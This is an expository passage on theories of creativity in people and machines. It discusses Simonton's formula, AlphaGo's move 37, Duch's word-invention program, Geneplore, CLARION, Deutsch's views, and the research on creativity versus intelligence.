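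Simonton accepts that creators need some knowledge of their field, but he argues that an idea generated entirely by existing expertise is obvious and so not creative. For example, the Lorentz-Fitzgerald contraction and Einstein's special theory of relativity both explained the null result of the Michelson-Morley experiment, using equivalent equations. Simonton rates Einstein's explanation as more creative because it relied less on the accepted principles of the field.

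This complicates the idea that creativity measures learning power. Once the robot has freed a wheel with its mast, it knows that the trick works and becomes more likely to use it, so both $v$ and $p$ rise and the score for repeating the trick falls towards zero. A system that knew everything relevant to a problem would get no credit for solving it. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019), who developed a more elaborate version of the formula, describe learning as the change in an idea's perceived utility after it has played out in its environment. On that account, a creative idea is one that teaches its creator a great deal. The creator need not be a powerful learner, though a powerful learner might keep reaching problems on which it still had much to learn.

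### Estimating the terms for a machine

In the formula, $p$ is the probability of an idea. A language model, unlike a person, assigns a probability to everything it writes, but this is the probability of one wording, and the model could have expressed the same idea in countless others. The model produces text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product becomes tiny even for dull text. If a passage has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its probability is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003.

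Researchers can instead give the model the same problem a thousand times and count how often the idea comes up. They then have to decide whether two answers express the same idea, which is the problem of fine and coarse descriptions again. The result also depends on how they word the problem and how much randomness they allow in token sampling.

Estimating $v$ is even harder. *Scientific Creativity* defines all three quantities by the scientist's own experience while solving the problem. For a machine, researchers need a substitute, such as the machine's forecast, recorded before testing, of how well an idea will work. The forecast can be badly calibrated, and asking for it may change what the machine does next. The automated measures of surprise that Ismayilzada and colleagues survey estimate how unexpected a product is, for example by how far a text departs from a statistical model's predictions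 or how distant successive parts of a story are in meaning. They don't estimate how much the producer knew about the product's value.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind that plays the board game Go, did have internal estimates of both kinds, and it produced a famous example of an apparently creative move. In March 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, so no program can check every continuation.

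Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, explains how AlphaGo chose its moves. A *policy network* identified promising moves, and a *value network* estimated how likely a position was to lead to a win. DeepMind trained the policy network on 28.4 million positions from games between strong human players until it could predict an expert's next move 56% of the time, then improved it through millions of games against earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo combined the two networks in a search that simulated possible continuations of the game. The search favoured moves that the policy network rated highly, but it also gave some preference to moves it had rarely tried, so it was not limited to the network's top choices. AlphaGo then played the move it had visited most often in the simulations.

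On move 37 of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. A Go proverb recommends the third line for territory and the fourth for influence, and professionals did not expect a stone farther from the edge at that point. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recalls that Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, automatically moved the stone to where he "knew" it should be. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said afterwards that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand.

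The move therefore surprised professional players, and a network trained on human games rated it unlikely. It was not unlikely for the complete program, because by the end of the search AlphaGo had examined this move more than any other. Silver's figure is the program's estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it.

These differences have a large effect on the result of Simonton's formula. Suppose the move's utility was 0.9. If we use the pre-search probability of one in ten thousand for $p$, and assume that AlphaGo knew little about the move's value, with $v$ at 0.1, then $c$ is about 0.81. After the search, the move was very likely and AlphaGo had a good estimate of its value. If we set both $p$ and $v$ to 0.95, $c$ is about 0.002.

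Simonton's definition favours the earlier reading, because he measures $p$ when work on the problem begins. But even then, 0.1 may be too low for $v$, since the value network could have rated the resulting position without simulating any games. If $v$ was already 0.8, $c$ falls to about 0.18. We cannot use the formula to settle whether the move was creative until we decide which parts of the program count as its prior knowledge.

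### Insight and the rules of Go

Halina set aside the question raised by the formula and compared AlphaGo with animals that solve problems by insight. Psychologists in her field define insight as the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error. Some ravens, for instance, can get food that hangs from a perch on a long string by pulling up a length of string, holding it down with a foot and pulling again. Some of them do this on their first attempt. Researchers often explain insight by an animal's ability to work through possible actions in its mind before it acts, and by its understanding of general properties of objects, such as rigidity and weight, which it can apply in unfamiliar situations.

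Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the capacity to work through actions in advance. Before it plays a move, it generates possible moves, tests them in simulated games and rejects those that turn out badly. But it lacks general understanding. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets a scoring bonus. Human players adapt easily to this small change, but AlphaGo could not play the variant successfully. Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacks the kind of insight animals seem to have, although she does not deny that it is creative.

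AlphaGo searched extensively, but not by brute force in Duede's sense, because its networks directed the search to a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Its simulated games were also trials of a kind, though an animal that rehearses its actions mentally does something similar. Neither the search nor the simulated trials show that move 37 was obvious. But the extensive search makes it unclear how much of the credit belongs to what AlphaGo had learned and how much to the computation available for each move.

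Halina goes further and argues that AlphaGo showed transformational creativity. She relies on Boden's description of a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. Professional Go players had such a way of thinking, which included proverbs and standard sequences of moves, and AlphaGo changed it radically. It often broke off a standard sequence early to play elsewhere, and it successfully used repeated crawls along the second line, a tactic players called "the route to defeat".

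In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) conclude instead that agents built on language models can combine and explore but can't transform, because these agents choose each step by predicting what would plausibly follow in human language. They allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns. AlphaGo suggests this exception could be large, since it also began by predicting human moves and was then trained to win.

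The disagreement also depends on which conceptual space has to change. AlphaGo played only legal moves, so move 37 was exploration relative to the rules of Go. It was a transformation only relative to the habits of human experts. Franceschelli and Musolesi concede that testing for transformational creativity is an open and potentially unsolvable problem, which is a reason for caution about both their denial and Halina's claim.

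### When machines set the standard

A solution can be non-obvious to experts but routine for the system that finds it. Livingston likewise observes that what is obvious to a highly skilled chess player is not at all obvious to a beginner. Professional Go players were less skilled than AlphaGo. Lee Sedol said after his match against AlphaGo that the program had shown that moves humans may have thought creative "were actually conventional".

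Someone who judges creativity by the product, as a patent examiner would, can accept that move 37 was creative however routine its production was. Judging by the process adds the requirement that the solution was non-obvious to its creator. Under this stricter requirement, a weak program that found move 37 only after a long search would deserve more credit than a strong one that found it at once. The requirement therefore makes creativity a poor measure of a system's capability, even if it captures something about how the system found the answer.

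Judging creativity by the product is difficult too, because what ordinary practitioners find obvious changes over time. Go players have studied AlphaGo's games and adopted some of its ideas, so a stone on the fifth line no longer surprises them as it did in 2016. If most practitioners in a field come to use capable AI systems, a solution that any of them could get by asking a standard system will be obvious by the patent test, even if no unaided person would have thought of it and it would have counted as non-obvious ten years earlier.

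An evaluator could compare every system with a fixed standard, such as the human professionals of 2016. Scores from different years would then be comparable, but as systems improved, more of their routine output would count as creative. If the evaluator updated the standard instead, a far more capable system might score no higher than its predecessor, because the practitioners it had to surprise would have improved just as fast.

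## Creativity as a function of its own

A solution can be new, effective and surprising to every expert in a field even when no one knows what in its maker produced it. Proponents of the function view think something specific in the maker produces such solutions, but they disagree about what it is, and each version of their view needs different evidence.

### Module, sequence or program

The *module* claim is that creativity has a component of its own, much as memory has its stores. If so, removing that component from an architecture, or damaging it in a brain, should reduce creativity while leaving memory, reasoning and learning about as good as before. Other damage should sometimes impair those abilities but spare creativity. Finding a brain region that is active while people invent things isn't enough to establish the claim, because the same region may be active during many other activities.

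On the *sequence* claim, all the parts are ordinary, and creativity depends on the order in which they work and how they pass results to one another. To test this, researchers would hold the parts fixed and change the arrangement. If two systems with the same knowledge and judgement differ only in how they alternate between producing ideas and judging them, and only one finds non-obvious solutions, then the arrangement matters. A proponent of the function view must also show that a good general learner would not discover the arrangement for itself, since otherwise it would not need to be built in.

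According to the *program* claim, a creative mind runs a different kind of program from one that merely learns, and no amount of further learning turns one into the other. The evidence would be systems that keep improving at everything learning can teach them, yet never produce creative results. This is hard to demonstrate, because a system that has not produced such results so far may do so later.

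All these claims face the same objection. When researchers describe how people create, they mostly mention memory, association and evaluation, which a mind needs for other purposes anyway. "Creativity" might then be a name for what these processes do together rather than for a separate function, just as "traffic jam" is a name for what many cars do together.

The same objection would apply to planning, however, which also consists of remembering, predicting and evaluating. Thórisson and Helgasson still list planning among the cognitive functions in the exchange that Duch and colleagues edited, and programmers write planners. So a capacity can have ordinary parts and still be a function. The objection succeeds only if the parts of creativity combine by themselves once they are good enough.

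### Duch's account of creative thought

Duch's theory is a version of the sequence claim, although his short 2012 comment does not make this obvious. In *Creativity and the Brain*, Duch calls creativity "a product of ordinary neurocognitive processes" and admits that any account of those processes is still speculative. The abstract of a later paper, *Experiments with computational creativity* (Duch, 2007), names three factors behind the invention of words: knowledge of the statistics of a language, imagination constrained by that knowledge, and filtering for the most interesting results. *Computational Creativity* (Duch, 2006) had listed only imagination and filtering, with experience constraining imagination.

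The knowledge is a network of associations, an idea that goes back at least to Sarnoff Mednick. *Creative Cognition* (Abraham and Windmann, 2007) describes his model as the most influential early one in the cognitive approach to creativity. In Mednick's network, concepts activate one another with different strengths, so "table" brings "chair" to mind more readily than it does more distant concepts. Duch describes the network in terms of the brain. A word links a group of neurons that represent its sound to others that represent how to say it and what it looks or feels like. Hearing the word also *primes* related words, making them easier to activate for a while.

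Imagination begins when a person works on a problem, which primes the circuits for everything that seems relevant. Activity fluctuates among these circuits, and fragments join into brief combinations. Most combinations make no sense and vanish before the person notices them. Strong associations make some combinations likely, while others hardly ever occur. On this account, problems that require creativity are difficult because the circuits that represent their features are only weakly connected, which makes the right sequence of activations unlikely.

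Filtering selects the few combinations worth keeping. Attention goes to combinations that arouse emotion, fit what the person expects or bring the goal closer, and the emotional response helps the brain strengthen the new connections. A partial solution can then prime further circuits, and the process continues.

Duch finds some support in an experiment on word pairs. People saw a prime for a fifth of a second and then judged whether two words were related. High scorers on creativity tests took longer to judge remotely related pairs, which he expected, because less creative people may have no remote connection to find. Nonsensical or unrelated primes also led people to call more pairs related. He suggests that a little noise can make a weak connection strong enough to have an effect. But the results had puzzled the experimenters, and he fitted his explanation to them afterwards, so they don't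 test his theory against a rival.

The account includes no mechanism used only for creativity. The same networks help people understand ordinary sentences, and Duch thinks that intelligence and creativity probably have a similar biological basis. He expects creative people to have denser connections and therefore richer associations. People learn many of those associations, so his position is close to the view that creativity is a measure of learning power. He still disagrees with that view about design. For example, nothing in Soar's decision cycle resembles loosely related fragments joining by chance.

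### A program that invents names

Duch proposed the invention of words as the simplest domain in which to study creativity, because researchers can both simulate it and observe people doing it. Pilichowski and Duch, in *BrainGene*, describe a program that turns a short description of a product into candidate names. It replaces neurons with statistics, but its steps correspond to the three factors:

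1. The user enters a description. For an e-book reader, this included words such as "books", "memory", "library" and "world".
2. The program adds related words from WordNet, a database of English, and then other forms of each word, so that "go" brings in "goes" and "went". The result is the *priming set*.
3. It cuts a large stock of English words into short, overlapping fragments and calculates how likely each fragment is. This table represents general knowledge of the language.
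4. It makes a second table from the priming set and adds it to the first, which makes fragments from the description more likely.
5. It builds new words from the likeliest fragments and scores them.
6. It rejects words that score badly, resemble existing words too closely or have no clear association with the priming set.

One of the names for the e-book reader was "memorld", which the authors list as novel. If the fragments are three letters long, its score is

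$$Q = P(\text{me})\,P(\text{m}\mid\text{me})\,P(\text{o}\mid\text{em})\,P(\text{r}\mid\text{mo})\,P(\text{l}\mid\text{or})\,P(\text{d}\mid\text{rl}),$$

where $P(\text{l}\mid\text{or})$ is the probability that "l" comes next after "or". Every fragment of "memorld" occurs in either "memory" or "world". The two words share the letters "or", where a program working with such fragments can cross from one to the other. Having "world" in the priming set makes that crossing more likely.

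The user sets the length of the fragments, which determines how tightly knowledge constrains imagination. With long fragments, the program mostly repeats words it already has, while with very short ones it becomes, in the paper's words, "completely spontaneous".

The program stores words without their meanings. It cannot connect "health" with "running" unless the user supplies both, and it uses obscene words as readily as any others. When the authors gave it the topic of aviation, it produced "jetmail", which seemed too good to be true. They found that it had only replaced "air" in "airmail", called this a kind of plagiarism and banned compound words from the dictionary. The program could not have made that judgement itself, because it had no standard for how much work an invention should involve.

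To compare the output with people's inventions, Duch and Pilichowski checked whether the names were already in use. Companies or websites had taken about two-thirds of those from various test runs, including "infoworld" and "travelnews". Duch reports that about three-quarters were taken for an earlier algorithm, which started from keywords such as "creativity", "journey" and "discovery". It produced "creatival" and "creativery", which were in use, and "digventure", which he considered new. He and Pilichowski conclude from such overlaps that the algorithm approximates some of the processes behind human creativity. In his 2007 abstract, Duch describes the results as "surprisingly similar to those created by humans".

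The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. People have registered an enormous number of website names, many of them made by attaching "info", "news" or "data" to another word. We would need to know how often a much cruder program produces names already in use to interpret the two-thirds figure. Some of the matches had no connection with e-books. A name already in use is also not historically new, so each match makes the program look more human but its output less original. Judges could instead rate human and program-generated names without knowing which were which. In *Creativity and the Brain*, Duch mentions comparing human and software-generated words only as something that would be interesting to do.

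BrainGene shows that a sequence of ordinary parts can produce passable names. Its designers had to write the sequence and the filters, as the function view predicts. But "memorld" sounds like an English word because the program used statistics it had extracted from English. A system that had also learned what words mean and which names people like might need few of the handwritten filters.

### Blind variation and selective retention

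Pilichowski and Duch present their program as an implementation of a much older theory. In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by *blind variation and selective retention*. The creator produces "thought trials" without knowing which will succeed, tests them and keeps the ones that work. For example, when Thomas Edison looked for a lamp filament, each candidate had to meet several requirements and often failed one of them, such as durability.

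A variation can be blind without being random. Someone who tries the keys on a ring in order is following a system, but doesn't know which key will fit. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he had wrongly equated blindness with randomness, although Campbell never required random variations. Simonton also regrets calling the theory Darwinian. Campbell was partly responsible for the confusion, since he gave examples and suggested criteria but no precise definition, and much later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified".

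Simonton now defines the opposite of blindness, *sightedness*, using the same quantities as his formula for creativity:

$$s = p \times u \times v$$

An idea is perfectly sighted if the creator is certain to produce it at once ($p=1$), it is fully useful ($u=1$) and the creator already knows that it is ($v=1$). Using the values invented earlier, the exploration robot's usual action of reversing to free its wheel has a sightedness of 0.81, compared with only 0.0045 for its first use of the sensor mast as a lever.

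Under these definitions, a highly creative idea must be blind. Creativity $c$ depends on $1-p$ and $1-v$, whereas sightedness depends on $p$ and $v$, and it follows that

$$\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{s} \leq 1.$$

The mast trick had a creativity of about 0.77, so its sightedness could not have been higher than about 0.015. But low sightedness doesn't guarantee creativity. A useless random command is completely blind and not at all creative, which is why the theory also needs selection.

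Simonton considers it a strength that the theory follows from the definition of creativity. But for the same reason, no experiment could find a highly creative idea that was not blind, so we can't learn anything about how minds work from the fact that creative ideas are blind. Experiments can still show how people generate their trials and how well they choose among them. Simonton also concedes that some of his attempts to derive testable predictions departed from Campbell's theory. He had applied it to whole published works, which are easier to count than thoughts, and predicted that people who produce more would have the same proportion of successes as everyone else. Several later studies challenged that prediction.

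In a 2012 comment in a collection he co-edited, Duch stressed that blind variation "is not random, it is biased in many ways". He attributed this bias to a creature's body and tools and to past experience, which makes some associations more likely than others. Values, needs, goals and preferences then bias the selection. He contrasted this with a single ant, which explores blindly but behaves rather rigidly.

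The psychologist Liane Gabora's main objection concerns this bias. In *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity* (2011), she argues that selection explains how things change only if the variation is close enough to random. If expertise and remote associations steer a thinker towards good ideas, they explain the result and selection explains little. She thinks creative people generate a few possibilities intelligently rather than many blindly.

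Gabora and Simonton had already argued over the 45 dated sketches that Picasso made for his painting *Guernica*. Simonton separated out the figures and asked people to arrange them by how close they seemed to the finished work. They largely agreed, and by their ordering Picasso had often backtracked. For example, he drew a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder, then abandoned the idea. Simonton took such detours as a sign of blindness. Gabora replies that a sketch that never reaches the canvas can still change how the painter conceives the whole. It also changes the standard by which he judges the next sketch, so the sketches never compete on equal terms.

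Simonton has since withdrawn the comparison with Darwin, and much of Gabora's criticism applies only to that comparison. Her point about bias still holds, and it is a problem for Duch, because the more experience guides the variation, the more of the creativity we should attribute to what the system has learned. If two robots had the same procedure for varying and selecting ideas, we would expect the better-informed one to be more creative, as the measure view predicts. Duch would need evidence from robots with equal knowledge, only one of which has the procedure.

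The theory of blind variation and selective retention also doesn't identify a single mechanism. Simonton (2001) says in the abstract of *Creativity as cognitive selection* that the theory recognises more than one cognitive process behind human creativity. A daydream, an analogy and a methodical series of tests could all produce blind variations. A cognitive function needs its own mechanism as well as its own job, and the theory specifies only the job.

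### Geneplore

Ronald Finke, Thomas Ward and Steven Smith described the processes in more detail in their book *Creative Cognition* (1992). Their model, Geneplore, takes its name from "generate" and "explore". In the generative phase, a person retrieves, combines and transforms material from memory to make a *preinventive structure*, such as an odd shape or an unusual pairing of words, which has no settled meaning yet. In the exploratory phase, the person looks for uses, interpretations and limitations of the structure. If the results are disappointing, they return to the generative phase to modify the structure or start again. Constraints on the final product can apply in either phase.

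The exploration robot might begin by representing its mast as a long, rigid object attached to its body, without any purpose in mind. It could then explore that idea and notice that long, rigid objects can serve as levers. A robot that represented the mast only as a support for sensors would be less likely to find this use.

Finke tested a similar idea on people. He gave them a few simple parts, such as a sphere, a hook and a tube, and asked them to imagine combining the parts into a useful object. In some experiments, they knew the object's category beforehand, such as furniture or toys. In another, they first imagined an interesting form, then learned the category and had to find a use for the form. Judges rated more of the inventions as creative when the form came first.

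This experiment is close to a proper test of the sequence claim, because the order changed while the parts and the kind of task stayed much the same. The result supports the claim. However, people adopted the new order because an experimenter told them to, so it may be a strategy that anyone can learn rather than a fixed feature of the mind. In Langley's terms, a designer might be able to add it as knowledge without changing the architecture.

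Ward also showed how strongly existing knowledge shapes the generative phase. He asked students to draw animals from a planet very different from Earth, and most drew symmetrical creatures with familiar sense organs and limbs. All the processes in Geneplore have uses outside invention, and the model presents creativity as a product of ordinary cognition. It includes little guidance on which process should run at a given moment, so a programmer would have to decide.

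### Insight in CLARION

Sébastien Hélie and Ron Sun made those decisions in *Incubation, Insight, and Creative Problem Solving* (2010). Their explicit–implicit interaction theory is implemented in CLARION, an architecture Sun developed that stores knowledge at two levels. The explicit level contains rules and concepts that a person could put into words. The implicit level uses a neural network to hold associations that people use but can't state. Both levels can work on the same problem at once, and the model combines their results.

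The combined result gives each candidate answer a probability, and the highest probability serves as the model's confidence. If it is above a threshold, the model outputs an answer. Otherwise the results go back into both levels for another round. Hélie and Sun use this loop to explain the stages of creative work that Graham Wallas described in 1926. Preparation is mostly explicit. During incubation, the person is no longer deliberately working on the problem, but implicit processing continues. Insight occurs when confidence crosses the threshold, which can feel sudden even though confidence has been rising gradually. The person then checks the answer explicitly.

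In one of the experiments they simulated, published by Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks in 1993, participants tried to solve puzzles that seem to require insight. In one puzzle, a dealer is offered a coin dated 544 B.C. and calls the police. The coin must be a forgery, because nobody at the time could have known they were living "before Christ". Partway through, some participants had to describe how they were trying to solve the puzzle, while others did something unrelated. Those who described their thinking solved about 36% of the puzzles, and the others about 46%.

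Hélie and Sun represented the verbal description as a shift of weight from the implicit level to the explicit one. With less help from remote associations, the model solved fewer problems, and its success rates came close to those of both groups. The theory can therefore accommodate the result, but the fit isn't strong confirmation, because a modeller who can choose the size of the shift has considerable freedom to match a difference between two percentages.

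CLARION provides a working mechanism for the sequence claim, but no part of that mechanism exists only for creativity. Hélie and Sun assume that explicit and implicit processes cooperate in most tasks, so disabling either the explicit or the implicit level would damage far more than insight. The model also weakens Duch's complaint that cognitive architectures had not yet incorporated the mechanisms of creativity, since CLARION was one of the nine architectures that Thórisson and Helgasson compared. Duch had earlier praised Copycat, a program from Douglas Hofstadter's group in which many small software agents build and destroy structures while the links between concepts change in length. He could reply that neither model covers the whole range of everyday creativity he had in mind.

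### Deutsch's distinct kind of program

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford known for his work on quantum computing, makes the program claim. He develops it in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in *Creative Blocks*, an essay of 2012. By "creativity" he means the ability to create new explanations, which are accounts of what exists and why it behaves as it does. His argument has roughly these steps:

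1. A universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. Some possible program therefore has human creativity.
2. Explanations often refer to things that nobody has observed, and no quantity of data dictates which explanation to adopt. Someone has to conjecture it and then criticise it.
3. Ordinary machine learning extracts patterns from data in order to do better by a standard that somebody chose in advance.
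4. Improving such learning therefore yields better predictions and performance, but not the ability to create explanations.
5. To build a creative machine, people must first understand how that ability works and then write a program of that kind.

He uses the calendar to show how explanations differ from extrapolations. During the twentieth century he saw thousands of dates, all in years beginning with "19". He was not surprised when the years changed to "20", because he understood how calendars work. He compares hoping that general intelligence will emerge without such understanding to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough.

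Deutsch's position conflicts with the measure view more sharply than Duch's theory does. Thórisson and Helgasson place creativity on a spectrum, with better learners higher up. Deutsch thinks that people can in principle create any explanation, and that a system either has this universal ability or lacks it.

The step from the third premise to the fourth is the weakest. A program that only extrapolated the first two digits of the year would get the calendar wrong, but a program that had learned to count would not. Data never determine a single rule, but every learner prefers some rules to others, and it may prefer those that describe how the data arose. The exploration robot has to build models of causes it can't observe. If that counts as learning, some learning already produces modest explanations.

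Deutsch could answer that designers fix in advance what such a robot can represent, whereas new explanations introduce new concepts. But a learner could represent its hypotheses as programs in a general-purpose language, which can express any computable model. The difficulty would then be finding good programs among far too many to try. People reach good conjectures after very few attempts. Deutsch believes that a program of an unknown kind makes this possible, while a defender of the measure view would attribute it to what people have learned from earlier problems, including how to search for solutions.

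He also points out that the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees are small, so there may be only one missing idea. This also fits the measure view. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and a few genetic changes could enlarge a brain without giving it a new kind of program.

Conjecture and criticism also look much like variation and selection, so Deutsch may not have described anything beyond generating ideas and evaluating them. He would say that naming these activities does not explain them, and that someone who can't program a capacity has not understood it. His own account gives a reason to look for a creative function, but it does not meet that standard either, because it does not yet describe a mechanism that a designer could build.

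In his earlier writing, Deutsch denied that behaviour alone could show that a machine had general intelligence. At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a hypothetical language model, GPT-8. In Altman's example, the model had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain which problem it had been thinking about, why it had chosen that problem and how it had reached the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

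The requirement for a story is harder to check than the theory itself, because a language model can write a plausible story of a discovery whether or not it is true. Investigators would have to compare the story with records of what the model did. If the story proved true, and the model had been trained in the way Deutsch calls ordinary, his fourth premise would be false.

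## Whether humans have a separate creative ability

The module claim holds that creativity has a component of its own. People are the obvious place to look for one, because psychologists have tested human creativity for more than seventy years and neurologists have seen it change in patients with brain damage. If creativity is a separate ability, brain damage should be able to impair it while sparing other abilities, it should depend on a brain system that does little else, and creativity scores should vary independently of intelligence. Independent scores would be the weakest evidence, because scores from a badly made test also fail to correlate with other measures.

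### Guilford's divergent production

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford argued for a separate ability in a 1950 address to the American Psychological Association. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he described distinct capacities of creative people, such as generating many, diverse and original ideas. He later included these capacities in his Structure of Intellect, a model that combined five mental operations with the kinds of material they work on and the kinds of result they produce. One operation, *convergent production*, is finding the single correct answer that intelligence tests usually require. Another, *divergent production*, which most researchers now call divergent thinking, is finding many answers to a question that has no single right one. Guilford therefore considered it distinct from what IQ tests measure but still part of the intellect, as memory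 is.

He supported the model with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations among many tests. But he adjusted his factors towards the pattern his theory predicted. In 1973 John Horn and John Knapp showed that this procedure supported theories they had generated at random almost as well. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) reports that most models of intelligence do include creative abilities, but usually as a narrower ability beneath general intelligence.

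Researchers most often measure divergent thinking with Guilford's *alternative uses test*. In one version, people have two minutes to name as many original uses as they can for an object such as an umbrella or a shoe. Suppose someone answers that a shoe could prop open a door, hammer in a tent peg, crack a nut or hold a cactus. The *fluency* score is four, the number of answers. *Flexibility* is the number of categories, which is three if the scorer treats hammering and cracking as the same kind of use. *Elaboration* is the amount of detail in the answers. *Originality* depends on how rare each answer is in the sample or on judges' ratings.

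Rarity is a poor measure of originality. People who give more answers are more likely to include a rare one, so their originality scores rise with their fluency. Rarity also depends on the size of the group, since an answer that is unique among thirty people may be common among three thousand. Judges avoid this problem but apply varying standards. Nobody checks whether a suggested use, such as cracking a nut with a shoe, would work, so even a very high score doesn't show that someone can produce solutions that are creative in the strong sense.

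### The correlation with intelligence

A 2005 meta-analysis by Kyung Hee Kim pooled the results of 21 studies covering 45,880 people and found a correlation of 0.174 between intelligence and divergent thinking, according to the psychologist Kirill Miroshnik. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is only 3%.

Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, repeated Kim's analysis with 112 studies and 34,610 people. They excluded about a third of the correlations to prevent fluency from contaminating the other scores, and found an average correlation of 0.25. This was higher than Kim's figure because they corrected for unreliable measurement, which Kim had not done, and not because the relationship had grown stronger.

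An unreliable test gives the same person different scores on different occasions or with different judges. These errors have nothing to do with intelligence, so they dilute any correlation with it. The usual correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_D \times R_I}},$$

where $R_D$ and $R_I$ are the reliabilities of the divergent thinking test and the intelligence test, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. When a study didn't report them, Gerwig and colleagues used averages of 0.78 and 0.79. With those values, an observed correlation of 0.19, their uncorrected figure for the period Kim covered, becomes 0.24.

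This kind of error can't explain most of the gap between the two abilities. If both tests measured the same thing with these reliabilities, the observed correlation would still be about 0.78. The correlation also depends on what researchers score and how they run the test. Gerwig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 for fluency, but 0.31 to 0.37 under the conditions most favourable to a relationship, such as when researchers told people to be creative and scored their originality. When researchers presented the task as a game, the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero.

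A single test also measures skills specific to it, such as knowing a lot about shoes. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving several tests of each ability and estimating how strongly the factors shared by each set of tests correlate. When Paul Silvia reanalysed an early study of 151 children this way, its correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.22. Emily Frith and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.63 between general intelligence and creative thinking. That is about as high as the correlation between fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge, which psychologists treat as two parts of intelligence. If estimates like Frith's are right, divergent thinking is no more separate from intelligence than those two parts are from each other.

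Creative achievement in real life is also only weakly related to intelligence. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of 0.16 across 30 studies, with a stronger relationship in science than in the arts. But achievement also depends on training, opportunity and luck, so a low correlation with intelligence doesn't point to a creative ability in particular.

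A more basic limitation of correlations is that they describe differences between people, so they can't detect a mechanism that everyone has to about the same degree. Nearly everyone has two lungs, so the number of lungs predicts almost nothing about who runs fastest, even though running depends on them. A creative mechanism shared equally by all healthy people would be just as hard to find by correlating test scores.

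### The threshold hypothesis

Many psychologists have suspected that intelligence matters for creativity only up to a point. According to the *threshold hypothesis*, creativity rises with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, above which the relationship weakens or disappears. If this were true, something other than intelligence would have to explain why some very intelligent people are more creative than others.

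Guilford thought that a high IQ was almost necessary for divergent production but not sufficient for it. On a graph, people's scores would then fill a triangle, with low creativity at low IQs and every level of creativity at high ones. Guilford and a colleague found many such triangles but no IQ at which the average trend changed, and he rejected the threshold idea that researchers often credit to him.

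Of the nine earlier tests that Weiss and colleagues reviewed, four found no threshold and five found one, at IQs from 85 to 120. In one of the five, *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested 568 Chinese children and found the threshold at an IQ of about 109 for fluency and flexibility, and 117 for originality. The hypothesis includes no reason for a threshold and no predicted location, so researchers can keep trying different IQs until they find one. Splitting a sample at an IQ of 120 also produces a high group with a narrow range of scores, which lowers the correlation between IQ and creativity in that group even if the underlying relationship is the same throughout.

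Weiss and colleagues analysed data from 456 young people and 438 adults without splitting the samples, using three methods that treat intelligence as continuous, and found no break with any of them. The spread of creativity scores didn't widen as intelligence rose, which also counts against Guilford's triangle. However, fewer than fifty people in each sample had an IQ above 120, so Weiss and colleagues could have missed a modest change in that range. Kim had found correlations of 0.235 below 120 and 0.201 above it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* cites more recent support for intelligence as a necessary condition, but Weiss and colleagues warn that the method behind such findings is very sensitive to a few unusual scores.

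### Looking for creativity in the brain

In 2010 Arne Dietrich and Riam Kanso reviewed 72 brain imaging and electrical recording experiments on divergent thinking, artistic creativity and insight. The results were so inconsistent that Dietrich and Kanso concluded creative thinking doesn't depend on any single brain region or mental process. They also rejected the popular belief that it is a function of the right hemisphere.

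Many neuroscientists have since looked for patterns of connection between regions instead. The Paris Brain Institute describes a common hypothesis that two networks cooperate in creative thinking. The *default mode network*, which is active when attention turns inward, as in daydreaming, generates ideas spontaneously, and the *executive control network* directs thought towards a goal.

Roger Beaty and colleagues (2018) used such connections to predict how creative people's ideas would be. They scanned 163 people thinking of unusual uses for objects and measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. They fitted a statistical model to everyone but one person, used it to predict that person's score, and repeated this for each participant. Predicted and actual scores correlated at about 0.30, so the model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores. The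 predictive connections linked the default mode network, the executive control network, and a third network that helps the brain switch between them. None of these networks is specific to creativity. Frith and colleagues found that the networks predicting creative thinking and those predicting general intelligence shared 46% of their connections.

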